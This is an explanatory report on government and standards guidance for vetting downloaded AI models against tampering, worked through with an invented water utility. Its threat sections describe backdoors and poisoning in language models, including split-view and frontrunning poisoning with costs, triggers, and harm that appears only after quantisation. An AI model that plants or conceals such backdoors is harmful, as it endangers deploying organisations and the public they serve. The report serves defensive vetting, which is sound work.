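# Government security guidance on vetting externally developed AI models

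## The guidance, its authors and its readers

Since November 2023, security agencies and standards bodies in several countries have published advice for organisations that run externally developed artificial intelligence (AI) models, meaning models trained by another organisation. The advice concerns *vetting*, the checks an organisation makes before it starts using such a model and repeats when the model changes. The main worry is tampering, which can leave malicious code in a model's files or hidden harmful behaviour in the model itself. The advice comes from bodies including the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the cyber security centres of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and OWASP, a non-profit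 body of software security specialists. None of the documents is law. Organisations follow them by choice, or because a customer or regulator has asked them to.

### What a model file holds

A language model generates text by arithmetic. It turns the input text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and uses the result to determine which fragment of a word should come next. The output depends on a very large set of learned numbers, the *weights*. During training, a computer feeds the model a great deal of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A finished model file consists almost entirely of weights. A model with eight billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes if each weight takes up two bytes. The rest of the file, or of the folder it comes in, contains the vocabulary, a description of how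 the layers fit together, and in some formats program code that the computer runs when it opens the file. In a *serialisation attack*, an attacker hides malicious code there. Serialisation is the step that packs a model into a file for storage or sharing.

Few organisations train a large model themselves. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA wrote with six other agencies, describes a model's weights as the result of large amounts of computing power, collected and processed training data, and improvements to the algorithms. A hospital or a water company cannot pay for all that, so it uses someone else's model, either as a service on the supplier's computers or as a copy on its own. It can run a copy because some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download and run. Running a copy keeps the organisation's documents on its own computers, but the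 organisation then has to check the model file itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, says that pre-trained models are useful but can bring in a compromise that happened before the buyer received them.

A reviewer who is suspicious of ordinary software can often read its source code. If a programmer has hidden an instruction that sends a file to an outside address whenever a certain customer number turns up, the code must contain a condition that names or calculates that number. A patient reader with a search tool has a fair chance of finding it, although skilled attackers disguise such lines and reviewers miss plenty. A model has no such line to find, because its response to a particular word comes from small contributions by a great many weights. Most of those weights also take part in everything else the model does, and a single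 weight means nothing on its own. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal workings, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends explainable models partly for that reason, while conceding that the field is still evolving. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large language model and certify what it will do on every input.

This is why inspection can miss a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when given a particular input, the *trigger*. On other inputs the model performs normally. An attacker can create a backdoor by *data poisoning* (planting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves) or by *model poisoning* (maliciously altering the model itself).

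Security teams have good tools for checking whether a file is the one its maker published. A *hash* is a short value computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file. A *digital signature* adds cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved the file. *Provenance* is the record of where a model or dataset came from and who changed it. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM), a structured list of the data, models and software in an AI system, can carry part of that record. The Australian Cyber Security Centre explains for datasets, and applies to models by cross-reference, that checksums, hashes and signatures show that a copy matches its source but do not cover changes made before the source published it. For example, a developer's signature on a backdoored model would still be valid.

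An invented example helps test the advice. A water utility wants a language model to summarise maintenance reports and draft scripts, the short programs its engineers use for routine jobs. It would rather not send the reports to an outside company, since they show which pumps are failing and where. An engineer finds a suitable open-weight model from a well-known company, but the full version needs more memory than the utility's server has. The engineer instead downloads a compressed copy that a third party made and uploaded to a public sharing site. The copy stores each weight in about half a byte, compared with two bytes in the original. Compression changed nearly every number in the file, so its hash cannot match that of the company's original, even if the third party was honest and careful.

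### The documents

The oldest text is *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023. Nineteen international partners endorsed it, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025, "the UK Code"). Much of the later guidance builds on the Guidelines. The NSA and its partners wrote "the 2024 deployment guidance" to expand the sections on deployment, operation and maintenance. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025, "the 2025 data guidance") followed a year later and covers protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. The UK Code also drew on the Guidelines, and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is based on the UK Code. The Australian centre's text on supply chains (the revised version is "the 2026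 supply-chain guidance") refers readers to the Guidelines for wider advice.

The last two documents are reference works. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, usually cited as AI 100-2, is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. OWASP's LLM03:2025 is the supply-chain entry in a list of ten leading risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs).

| Date | Document | Issuer | Intended reader | Legal force |
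|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK NCSC, with CISA and other partners | Organisations that build AI systems, including on top of other people's models | Advice |
| April 2024 | 2024 deployment guidance | NSA, CISA, FBI; agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | Organisations that host AI systems others developed | Advice |
| November 2024 | LLM03:2025 | OWASP | Developers and security staff working on LLM applications | None; a specialists' list |
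| January 2025 | UK Code | UK government | Anyone who develops or deploys AI systems, or controls their data | Voluntary code |
| March 2025 | AI 100-2, 2025 edition | NIST | People who design, assess or manage AI systems | None; a reference work |
| May 2025 | 2025 data guidance | NSA, CISA, FBI; agencies of Australia, New Zealand, UK | Organisations that use AI in daily operations, including critical infrastructure | Advice |
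| December 2025 | EN 304 223 | ETSI | The same roles as in the UK Code | Voluntary standard |
| March 2026 (first version October 2025) | 2026 supply-chain guidance | Australian Cyber Security Centre; agencies of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, UK; NSA | Large organisations, infrastructure operators and governments that deploy or develop AI | Advice |

Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the NSA signed all three of the joint texts from 2024 on. Canada signed the first and the last, but not the 2025 data guidance. CISA and the FBI signed both of the NSA-led documents, but not the March 2026 text, where the NSA is the only American signatory. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, a news report on a joint paper of October 2026, lists CISA as co-author with the agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and mentions earlier joint guidance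 from the same five countries in May. CISA's absence in March should therefore not be read as a sign of a quarrel. An American operator that wants CISA's authority behind a particular check on a model will find it in the 2024 and 2025 texts, but not in the March 2026 one.

OWASP has no official standing, but governments rely on its work. The UK government lists OWASP among the references for ten of the thirteen principles in its AI security code. According to the Code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the science department hired John Sotiropoulos to write an implementation guide after respondents to the government's consultation asked for help in carrying out the Code. Sotiropoulos is a security architect at the firm Kainos and co-leads OWASP's top-ten list for LLM applications. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also refers its readers to that list. Because these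 documents cite one another and share some of their authors, a recommendation that appears in five of them has less support than five independent judgements would give it.

### Who is covered

The 2024 deployment guidance has the narrowest audience. It is for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems another entity designed and developed. The NSA and its partners consider it most applicable to systems on an organisation's own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high and the assets are valuable. It excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others, including the many whose only contact with AI is a subscription. An office whose staff type questions into a supplier's chatbot is therefore excluded, but would be covered if it loaded a model onto its own server. The exclusion makes sense because an organisation that hosts nothing has no file to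 hash and no server to isolate. The NSA and its partners add that some of the practices may not suit every environment and that readers should adapt them to their own uses and threats.

The UK government groups its readers by role. A *Developer* is any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. A *System Operator* is any business or organisation responsible for embedding or deploying one within its infrastructure, including contractors who do this for clients. *Data Custodians* control the permissions on the data a system needs and look after that data's integrity. *End-users* are the employees and consumers who use the system. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Nearly every principle in the Code begins by listing the roles it mainly applies to.

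A System Operator that adapts a model also becomes a Developer under the Code. It must then keep an audit trail, set up a separate environment for tuning the model, and put whatever it releases to users through a security assessment. The Code does not define how much change counts as adapting. Fine-tuning, which is further training on an organisation's own documents, surely does. Compression is less obvious. It changes the weights, so a plain reading would include it, but someone who runs a standard conversion tool may not think they have developed anything.

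Vendors that offer or sell models and components but play no part in developing or deploying them are "not likely to be in scope". The government refers them to two other codes, one for software and one for the governance of cyber risk. Resellers seem to fall into this group, as do sites that only host downloads, even though such a site may be the last party to handle a file before the customer. The government also warns that some of the Developer provisions are less applicable to systems with open-source models. Because of these two exceptions, fewer parties have duties towards someone who downloads a free model than towards the buyer of a supported commercial product.

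In the UK's voluntary Code, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a possibility. Under the Code, the requirements bind only organisations that claim to follow it, and these must meet every applicable "shall". The grading also helps a small team with little time decide what to do first. For example, a System Operator *shall* test a system before deploying it, and *should* use independent testers with relevant skills. The NSA-led guidance of 2024 mostly gives instructions without separating the essential from the desirable, although its conclusion has a short list of particularly important measures.

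### From the UK Code to a European standard

The UK government intended from the beginning for the Code to become an international standard. It consulted between 15 May and 9 August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. After publication the government submitted the text to ETSI, which issued it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. A formal approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard on the final day. National standards bodies from over 30 European countries took part, according to the ETSI magazine article *A world first* (2026). The UK took part through the British Standards Institution (BSI), as the AI Standards Hub explained while the consultation was under way.

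EN 304 223 keeps the Code's thirteen principles and five phases, and repeats its provisions almost word for word under new numbers. ETSI widened the definition of a System Operator to cover ongoing maintenance and linked the roles to the EU's 2024 AI Act. Developers can be "providers" under the Act, System Operators can be "deployers", and System Operators who change a system can also be providers. ETSI dropped the Code's table of typical cases, including the row that put pure vendors out of scope. Pure vendors are probably still out of scope, because ETSI still defines Developers as those who create or adapt a model or system, but EN 304 223 has no explicit statement of this. Both texts include data poisoning in their lists of defined terms, but not backdoors.

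The UK government does not appear to have brought the Code into line with the standard yet. In January 2025 it undertook to update both the Code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions. A year later techUK, the British technology trade association, wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update was coming "soon". In May 2026 the government's page for the Code still showed no update since its publication on 31 January 2025. The contents list of the *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 15 September, has no item on the subject either, though a newsletter can leave things out. The delay matters little to anyone doing the checks, because the two texts ask for the same things, but it matters more to someone drafting a contract, who has to decide which to cite.

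European Standards take effect country by country. ETSI gave the national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, shows that the Estonian edition has been valid since 31 December 2025. iTeh's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a retailer's listing, offers a 2026 Slovenian edition. Serbia published its own edition on 31 March, according to ISS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). The Slovenian and Serbian editions are in English, so they are the same text under a national number. It is unclear whether BSI published a British edition by the September deadline.

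The deadline bound standards bodies and created no duty for the organisations that run models. Estonia's EVS lists no related directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for EN 304 223. ETSI says the standard is positioned to support the AI Act's cyber security provisions, but in the same article it says that experts in JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act. That committee is preparing its own cyber security standard, EN 18282. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, shows a public enquiry that ran until 15 July 2026. An organisation with obligations under the AI Act would do well to follow that draft rather than assume that EN 304 223 will be enough to meet them.

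Readers also need to check which edition they have. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes made that March, shows that the revision added a section on testing how a model performs and another on quarantining and testing outside data. The October 2025 version lacks both. ETSI's standard cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for months when the standard was published. The two NSA-led texts still appear to be at version 1.0. The new joint papers published in 2026 cover other subjects. The May paper deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and the October paper deals with the cost and supply of AI usage. ETSI has also announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard to generative AI and cover topics including deepfakes, misinformation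 and copyright.

### The utility's place

The 2024 deployment guidance closely fits the water utility. The utility will run an externally developed model on its own premises, and most people would consider a water supply a high-value target. The guidance would not have applied if the utility had subscribed to a supplier's chatbot instead. The 2023 Guidelines fit less closely because they are mainly for those who build AI systems, but they also cover systems built on other people's models, such as a summarising tool built around a downloaded model.

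The 2025 data guidance names critical infrastructure owners and operators among its readers. Much of it deals with training data, which the utility has never seen. The passage most relevant to the utility covers organisations that take in a finished foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on. The NSA and its partners want the model's developer to give assurances about the training data, and they advise caution before using a model that comes without them. The 2026 supply-chain guidance applies to the utility both as an infrastructure operator and as an organisation that deploys AI. However, part of it consists of questions for a vendor, and the utility has no vendor, only the name of an account on a sharing site.

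Under both the UK Code and EN 304 223, the utility is a System Operator and its engineers are End-users. The utility is probably also a Data Custodian, since it controls the maintenance reports that go into the model. Going by ETSI's summary, the closest worked case in the implementation guide is a law firm that combines an open-access language model with confidential casework. If the utility fine-tunes the model on old reports, it becomes a Developer as well. It may also become one if it fetches the original weights from the company that trained them, checks their hash and compresses the model itself. This is the safer course because it removes the stranger from the supply chain, but on a plain reading it also counts as adapting the model. The extra duties are mostly records and tests that a careful utility would want anyway, so they are a poor reason to prefer the stranger's copy.

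NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's entry contain no requirements specifically for the utility. The utility can use the taxonomy to name the attacks it is concerned about and OWASP's entry as a list of things to check.

The third party who compressed the model is most likely a Developer, since the definition includes individuals. The Code and the standard both require Developers to release hashes for the model components they make available to others, so in principle the utility can expect a hash from the uploader. But both documents are voluntary, and the uploader may live anywhere and may never have heard of either. Even if the uploader publishes a hash, it will show only that the file reached the utility as the uploader left it.

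## Listing the threats to check for

Before a security team can check a model, it needs a list of what might be wrong with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST AI 100-2, names most of the threats for such a list and gives nearly every class of attack a numbered identifier. The identifiers help when a supplier, a consultant and a regulator use different words for the same attack. The taxonomy covers much more than a buyer needs, such as altered road signs that a car's camera misreads, so the team will spend most of its effort deciding which attacks to leave out.

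### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

They divide AI systems into predictive ones, which assign a label or a number, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. The utility's model is generative, but its engineers still have to read the half on predictive systems, because that half defines most kinds of poisoning and contains most of the material on defences.

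The life cycle has a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an attacker can interfere with the data, the weights or the training code. During deployment, the attacker works on a finished model, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. Any attack on training is over by the time a buyer downloads the model, so vetting mostly involves searching for what that attack left behind. Backdoors involve both stages, since the attacker plants the behaviour during training and the trigger has to reach the model later. The utility should therefore consider who can supply text to its model, such as a contractor who files maintenance reports. An attacker might also pick a trigger that will appear in the model's input without the attacker's help, such as the name of a new pump.

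An attacker may want to make the system unusable (an *availability breakdown*), make it produce output that suits the attacker (an *integrity violation*), or obtain confidential information (a *privacy compromise*). With generative systems, an attacker may also want to bypass the owner's restrictions on the system's output (*misuse enablement*). An integrity violation is the most serious threat to the utility, because a wrong summary could send a crew to the wrong pump, and a script with one harmful command could do damage as soon as an engineer runs it.

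Access means what the attacker can control. Someone who edits a web page that a developer later collects controls a tiny share of the training data, while the stranger who compressed the utility's copy controlled the whole model. Knowledge ranges from *black-box*, where the attacker knows almost nothing about the system, to *white-box*, where the attacker knows everything, including the training data. Outsiders can study an open-weight model for as long as they like, so they are close to white-box attackers, but those who have not seen the training data are strictly *grey-box*.

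### The classes that concern a downloaded model

Every identifier consists of "NISTAML" and a number. The first two digits stand for a family: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for the supply chain. A third digit identifies the class. One class can serve several goals, so its number may not show all of them. Data poisoning, for example, has an availability number, .013, but for generative systems Vassilev and colleagues also list it under integrity.

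*Supply-chain attacks* (.05) reach the victim through something that a supplier provided. The only numbered entry in this family is .051, supply-chain model poisoning, in which an attacker offers a maliciously designed pre-trained model for other people to build on. This entry is the closest in the taxonomy to the utility's situation. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived later fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived extra safety training, so the utility cannot count on removing a backdoor by training the model further on its own reports.

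*Model poisoning* has two more numbers, .011 for attacks meant to degrade the model and .026 for attacks meant to change particular outputs. In one method, TrojNN, the attacker derives a trigger from a finished network and then retrains the network on outside data that contains the trigger. Someone who had only downloaded the model could do this, so the uploader belongs on the utility's list of suspects. The utility can ignore most other research on model poisoning because it concerns federated learning, in which many participants train one model together.

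*Backdoor poisoning* (.023) makes a model behave as the attacker chose whenever the input contains a trigger. In the earliest example, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the resulting classifier gave the false label to any picture with the patch. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that switches off the model's restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues also list backdoor poisoning under privacy for generative systems, so the utility should allow for a trigger that makes the model disclose information. A variant in which the attacker cannot choose the labels (.021) appears only in the list for predictive systems.

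A downloaded model with a backdoor falls under both .051, which covers how the tampering reached the victim, and .023, which covers what the model does as a result. A threat list should therefore include both numbers.

*Targeted poisoning* (.024) changes the output for a small number of inputs that the attacker selected in advance. The utility's model might give wrong advice about one make of valve and be right about everything else. In language models, targeted poisoning differs little from a backdoor. One of the taxonomy's examples is a model that gets its summary wrong whenever the query contains a particular word. Another example of poisoning, a coding model poisoned to suggest insecure code, is a concern for anyone who plans to run scripts that a model drafts.

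*Availability poisoning* makes a model worse at everything. The attacker can tamper with the data (.013, or .012 where the attacker cannot choose the labels) or with the model (.011). It is usually the easiest class to notice, because ordinary measures of accuracy fall. Vassilev and colleagues describe a stealthier case that is relevant to water companies. Some plants use a predictive model to detect attacks on their control systems and retrain it on readings from the plant. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss a later attack.

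One serious threat to the utility has no number of its own. In a closing discussion, Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can exploit widely used compression methods (*quantisation*) so that a model looks benign at full precision and turns harmful once compressed. The utility would still be at risk if it compressed the original weights itself, because whoever prepared them could have designed them to behave this way. It should therefore test the compressed copy that it will run, even if others have already tested the original.

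Readers who follow EN 304 223 to the taxonomy will find the older edition. It is labelled 2023, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) published it in January 2024, also under the title *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its keywords already included data poisoning, backdoor attacks and large language models, so the revision did not introduce these subjects. NIST describes the new edition's section on generative AI as updated and restructured. The new edition also adds two authors, one from the US AI Safety Institute and one from the UK AI Security Institute.

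A team should work from the 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* because its index matches the identifiers in the 2026 supply-chain guidance. NIST acknowledges on the edition's catalogue page that there is an error on page x, where the index begins, so any index number is worth checking against the section it refers to.

### Key questions

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2026 supply-chain guidance gives each risk a "key question" and, where possible, the matching NIST identifiers. The table contains shortened versions of the questions.

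| Risk | Key question, in short | NIST identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality or biased data | Where does the training data come from, and is it any good? | None, because nobody intended harm |
| Data poisoning | How do you know that nobody tampered with the training data? | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 |
| Training data exposure | How do you limit the damage if training data leaks? | .031 to .034, .037, .038 |
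| Serialisation attacks | How do you verify a saved model? | Part of .05 |
| Model poisoning | How do you know that nobody maliciously modified the model? | .011, .026, .051 |
| Malware hidden in the model | How do you know that the model contains no malware? | Part of .05 |
| Evasion attacks | How does the design help the model cope with unusual inputs? | .022, .025 |
| AI software | Do the libraries around the model add weaknesses? | No mapping |
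| Infrastructure and hardware | How do you keep the number of ways in small? | No mapping |
| Third-party services | How do you avoid the effects of someone else's poor security? | No mapping |

The mapping is only partial for serialisation attacks and for malware hidden in a model's weights or metadata. Both fall somewhere under .05, but the only numbered class there is model poisoning, so neither has its own identifier. This is because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of machine learning, and leave conventional attacks to existing taxonomies. The boundary is blurred, though, because they also describe supply-chain poisoning as adding malicious code to a model. A team that copied only the numbered classes could miss the one threat that runs code on its server when someone opens the file.

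Backdoors also need a cross-check, because the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes them under model poisoning but lists NIST's number for backdoor poisoning, .023, under data poisoning. A reader who looks up only the model-poisoning numbers will miss the main section on backdoors in NIST's taxonomy.

The utility has no vendor to answer these questions. It can examine the saved file, but only the original developer can explain where the training data came from.

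### How poison gets in upstream

An honest developer can release a poisoned model because developers collect training text and images from a vast number of websites they do not control. In the 2025 data guidance, the NSA and its partners describe two cheap ways for an outsider to exploit this.

*Split-view poisoning* works on datasets that consist of web addresses. The curator checks the material at those addresses once and publishes the list, and each developer downloads the material later. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire. An attacker buys them and puts different material at the same addresses, so developers download something the curator never saw. The NSA and its partners say an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60.

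*Frontrunning poisoning* works on sites such as Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its contents twice a month at known times. An attacker makes a malicious edit just before the site copies the page. Volunteers may correct the page within the hour, but the published copy still contains the edit. According to the NSA and its partners, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

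The NSA and its partners attribute this work to "various industry professionals" in 2023. The original study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, estimates how much of a dataset an outsider could control and at what price. The $60 would have bought control of roughly 70,000 images, or 0.01% of COYO-700M, a collection of about 700 million images with captions. The Wikipedia figure is an estimate of what well-timed edits could have reached. None of these figures measures damage to a finished model. The dollar amounts are for image collections, so the Wikipedia estimate is more relevant to a language model. Small shares still matter, because an attacker may need to poison only a small part of the data.

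Curators and developers have some defences, but the utility cannot apply them to a model that somebody else has already trained. A curator can publish a hash of every item so that developers can discard anything that has changed. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. Text that a developer gathers straight from the open web has no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA and its partners suggest relying on material that appears on many separate sites, and advise organisations that cannot do the necessary checks to avoid open-web data for now.

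### Three cases of tampering

Suppose the utility's model contains a backdoor that adds a harmful command to certain scripts. How the backdoor got there matters, because a check that works against one kind of tampering can be useless against another.

The uploader, or someone who took over the uploader's account, may have altered the file after its release. The developer's own copy is clean, so if the utility had downloaded a supposedly exact copy, it could detect the change by comparing hashes. This doesn't work for a compressed copy, because compression changes the hash even when nobody has tampered with the file.

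A developer may have trained the model on poisoned data without knowing it. Any backdoor this creates will be in every copy, including the one with the developer's valid signature. Asking about data sources and filtering can help, because an honest developer would also want to find the problem. The NSA and its partners advise buyers to seek a certificate that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer who was unaware of the poisoning could sign that in good faith.

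The developer, or one employee acting alone, may also have planted the behaviour on purpose. The hash would still match and the signature would still be valid. The developer's answers are worth little, since the person answering may be the attacker or may not know what a colleague did. The utility has to rely on its own tests, which cannot rule out a backdoor, and on limiting what the model can do. Vassilev and colleagues treat deliberately planted exploits as a significant concern.

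NIST uses the same identifier, .051, for a maliciously designed model whether a stranger or its original developer designed it, so a threat list needs a separate column for who did the tampering. A model can also have several developers, as when one company fine-tunes a model that another trained. The same possibilities then arise at each step, and the NSA and its partners warn that a compromised model can compromise others built on it.

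### The utility's threat list

A taxonomy lists threats without explaining how a buyer can find them. Vassilev and colleagues also describe defences and their weaknesses, but they deliberately don't cover how an organisation should decide whether to use a model. The utility therefore has a list of threats to look for, some of which may have no reliable check.

The utility should put malicious files first, ahead of poisoning, because the evidence for them is firmer. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out, because the attacker needs some control over training. They list three real cases: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, a campaign of millions of emails targeted Gmail's spam filter, and attackers tried to make the scanning service VirusTotal misclassify ransomware. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, which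 the utility's downloaded model will not do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that hostile actors are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it does not name any. For malicious files, it cites research from 2025 that found them still reaching popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them.

| What to look for | NIST identifier | Who would have done it | What it could mean for the utility |
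|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when the model loads | Part of .05 | Uploader, or anyone who handled the file | An attacker gets into the server before the model has written a word |
| Malware hidden in weights or metadata | Part of .05 | Uploader, or anyone who handled the file | Antivirus software passes the file, and the malware runs later |
| Weaknesses in the software that runs the model | None | Often nobody; sometimes an attacker who tampered with a library | An attacker gets in through a library |
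| Backdoor added to the compressed copy | .051, .023 | Uploader | A phrase in a report makes the model add a harmful command to a script |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | .023 | An outsider who deceived the developer | The same, but in every copy of the model |
| Backdoor planted in the original | .051, .023 | Developer or an employee | The same, with a valid signature |
| Harm that appears only after compression | None | Whoever prepared the full-size weights | Tests on the original find nothing |
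| Errors on chosen subjects | .024 | Any of the above | Wrong advice about one make of valve |
| Poor performance across the board | .011, .013 | Any of the above, or nobody | Bad summaries, perhaps only because compression lost too much detail |

The utility can leave evasion attacks off the list, since it is not using the model as a spam filter or an intrusion detector. Hidden instructions in maintenance reports are a danger, but inspecting the download would not reveal them because they arrive after the model is in use. The utility can also leave out training data exposure for now, because none of its data went into the model. If the engineers later fine-tune the model on old reports, they should add that risk, because an attacker who can query the model may be able to extract parts of those reports.

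## Questioning the supplier

Several threats on the utility's list happen before the download, such as an outsider planting text in the training data or an employee altering the weights. The file does not show whether these happened, so the utility has to ask the model's developers. The guidance has plenty of advice on what to ask for, but most of it assumes the supplier has sold something and wants to keep the customer.

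### What to ask for

The 2024 deployment guidance from the NSA and its partners tells organisations to require a *threat model* from the primary developer of the AI system. This is a written account of how someone might attack the system and how to prevent it. The team that installs the system uses it to plan further protections. The advice suits a finished product, but the utility is assembling its own system from a downloaded model, a server and some software, so nobody else can write the threat model for the whole system. The company that trained the model could contribute part of it. The UK Code requires Developers to tell System Operators about any security threats they could not resolve.

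In their 2024 guidance, the NSA and its partners ask for little information about training data. They advise buyers to examine the list of data sources "when available". For data from third parties, they suggest contract terms based on two of CISA's performance goals, which cover how suppliers report security incidents and vulnerabilities. A similar term would be useful in a contract for a model, because it would require a developer who discovered poisoned data after the sale to tell the customer.

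The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a longer list in its 2026 supply-chain guidance, which tells organisations to identify their suppliers, distributors and subcontractors and to carry out *due diligence* on vendors, meaning to investigate a company before relying on it. This should cover the vendor's security, its handling of data and the risks from its own suppliers. A contract could give the buyer a right to audit, set continuity requirements, restrict the vendor from training on the buyer's data and divide responsibility for security. Some of these terms matter mainly for a hosted service. If the model runs on the utility's own isolated server, the developer never receives the maintenance reports, so it cannot train on them.

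The UK government treats a component separately from the company behind it. Under Provision 2.4, anyone who uses an external component *shall* assess its AI-specific security risks and carry out due diligence. Under Provision 2.7, anyone who "chooses to work with an external provider" *shall* investigate the provider and *should* ensure that it follows the Code. The downloaded model is clearly a component, but it is doubtful whether the utility "works with" a company whose file it downloaded, or with the stranger who compressed it. On a narrow reading, the utility must assess the file but need not investigate its makers. It should investigate them anyway, because it cannot judge the file's history without knowing who handled it.

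Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* suggests ways to meet both provisions. An organisation can require staff to use only trusted and approved sources for components. It should record each component's source, version, licence and history, and keep related documents such as the *model card*, the description that a developer publishes with a model. It should also ask providers for evidence that they follow the Code. If a provider has none, a small organisation can assess the provider's published documents itself and record its findings on a wiki page. The utility could do all of this, but its findings would be only as reliable as the documents.

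OWASP's supply-chain entry advises buyers to vet suppliers and their terms and conditions, and to keep an inventory of components and licences. Licences need particular care with a compressed copy of a model, because the uploader may have labelled it with a different licence from the one the developer chose. The developer's terms may still apply, so the utility should read both licences.

### The AI bill of materials

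A buyer could find answers to many of these questions in one document, an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require and maintain an AIBOM or equivalent documentation for AI products, and to favour models with an AIBOM that lists training data sources and known limitations. The centre describes AIBOMs as still emerging, so a buyer who insisted on one might have few models to choose from.

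For the utility's copy, a useful AIBOM would identify the original model and its exact version, the datasets behind it, any later fine-tuning, the tool and settings the uploader used for compression, and the software needed to run the result. The model's ancestry is especially important because if someone later finds a backdoor in the original, the utility will need to know that its own copy, which may have a different name, was made from it. In their 2025 data guidance, the NSA and its partners likewise advise buyers to track the training data used in different model lineages.

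An AIBOM is still only its author's account. An attacker could write a plausible one, and an honest developer who unknowingly used a poisoned dataset would list it under its usual name. The document is therefore less useful for deciding whether a model is clean today than for checking later whether a newly discovered problem affects it.

### Certifying the training data

The NSA and its partners went further in 2025 than in 2024. They advise buyers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate from model providers that their systems are free from known compromised data, in addition to seeking assurances about data sources. The provider signs its own certificate, and the agencies do not ask for an outside auditor. They also do not provide standard wording or specify how thoroughly the provider must check before signing or how long the certificate remains valid. They do not name any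 developer that issues one.

The word "known" lets a developer sign truthfully before anyone has found the poisoned data, so a certificate is unlikely to cover the most carefully planted material. The UK government says in the Code that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. But no careful developer could sign a certificate without the word "known". The NSA and its partners call filtering training data a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods.

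Certificates from dataset curators, further up the supply chain, have a similar gap. The NSA and its partners want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Split-view poisoning changes the pages after publication, so the certificate could be accurate and the developer could still download poisoned data.

A developer can also sign a false certificate about the data, either dishonestly or without knowing what a colleague did. Even if the certificate is true, the model would still be dangerous if the attacker had altered its weights directly.

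If the utility downloads an open-weight model, it may not be able to get a certificate. It has usually paid nothing and signed no contract, and common open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide the work "as is", without a warranty. The developer may have nobody assigned to answer questions from the public, and the uploader may be known only by a username. If that uploader signed a false certificate, the utility would have nobody it could hold responsible.

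A certificate can be useful even if it doesn't prove that a model is clean. Someone at the company has to sign it, and will probably want to know first what colleagues checked. If the statement turns out to be false, the buyer has a written record of the promise, and a contract can set consequences, such as making the supplier pay for a replacement. Large customers could also make certificates a condition of purchase, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep better records. These benefits justify requiring a certificate from a commercial supplier, but they do little for the utility, which has no money to withhold and no contract to enforce.

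The NSA and its partners also say that model providers should ideally be able to describe their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. This would be more useful than a certificate alone. Buyers should review such claims before accepting a model. For example, a developer could add poisoned examples to a trial dataset and report how many its filter removed. A buyer could then ask what kinds of poisoned examples the trial included and which ones the filter missed.

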